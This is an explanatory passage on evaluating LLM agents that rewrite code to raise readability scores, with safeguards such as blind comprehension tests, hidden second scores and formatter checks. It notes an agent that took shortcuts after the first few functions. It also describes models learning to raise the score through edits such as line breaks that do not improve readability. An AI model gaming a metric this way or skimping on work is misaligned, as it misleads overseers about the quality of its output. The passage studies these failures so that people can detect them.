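People can't test every edit an agent makes. In the first of Archibald and Thijssen's two experiments, the agent completed 1,453 rounds of changes, so having ten people read the code after each round would have taken 14,530 readings. The agent did worse before the researchers used any score. It analysed the first few functions carefully and then took shortcuts, so in large programs it properly analysed only 10% to 15% of the functions.

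Some edits that improve a score clearly help. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, a function that returns the nth even number had separate branches for 1, 2 and 3, although its general formula already covered them. The model reduced it to a single line:

```python
return (n - 1) * 2
```

Cyclomatic complexity fell from 4 to 1, and the function still returns the same numbers.

Even an imperfect score can be useful for choosing between versions. Suppose a model writes ten versions of a program without optimizing for the score, and the score correlates at 0.6 with how readable people find them. If both follow bell curves, the version with the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the score and 0.9 above average in readability, which is 60% of the gain in score.

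This calculation probably makes current scores look better than they are, because their correlations of around 0.6 come from comparing unrelated snippets rather than versions of one program. It also fails if the model learns which edits raise the score, because the model can then produce versions that differ mainly in ways the score gets wrong, such as line breaks. The correlation from the original validation no longer applies to those versions. Choosing from a few independently written versions is therefore safer than letting an agent edit for hundreds of rounds to raise the score.

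### Checking whether the gains are real

The strongest safeguard is to test readers on a task that plays no part in the optimisation. Researchers should choose the task and the sample of programs in advance, hide all scores from the readers, and show each reader only one version of a program, either the original or the optimised one. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) describes a suitable design for comments. In a timed task, 22 students repaired programs that had the original comments, comments from language models or no comments, and each student saw only one version of each program.

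Readers could also look for small changes researchers made to the code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants found 88.5% of such changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. The task can therefore detect differences in how well people know a program. But readers should be new to the code, because people who have seen it before can find some changes from memory.

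Asking people which version of code they prefer is quicker than testing whether they understand it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025) had 45 students compare original methods with a language model's versions, shown in random order. This could reveal edits that readers dislike, but preferences are opinions and don't measure how well readers understand the code.

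Between human tests, researchers can monitor a second score that the agent never receives. It has to use different measurements from the first, or the same trick may improve both. Posnett's formula would be a poor check on operator density, because splitting the line in the price example adds three lines, which raises its *z* by 1.2. Cognitive complexity would not change, which would suggest that only the layout had improved. The second score stops being independent if researchers keep adjusting the agent until both scores rise.

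Researchers can also check a gain in the score by rewriting the code in new ways that preserve its behaviour. They can run the original and optimised code through the same automatic formatter, which sets line breaks by fixed rules, and score both again. A gain that came only from splitting lines should mostly disappear. They can also replace the names in the optimised code with meaningless ones. If this no longer lowers the score, the agent may have moved the code into a range where names don't affect the score.

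Code optimised for readability also has to keep working. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) reports that when a language model repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable, functional correctness fell by less than 1% per round. Even so, a 1% loss per round would total almost 10% after ten rounds, so researchers should run the original program's tests after every round and discard any version that fails.
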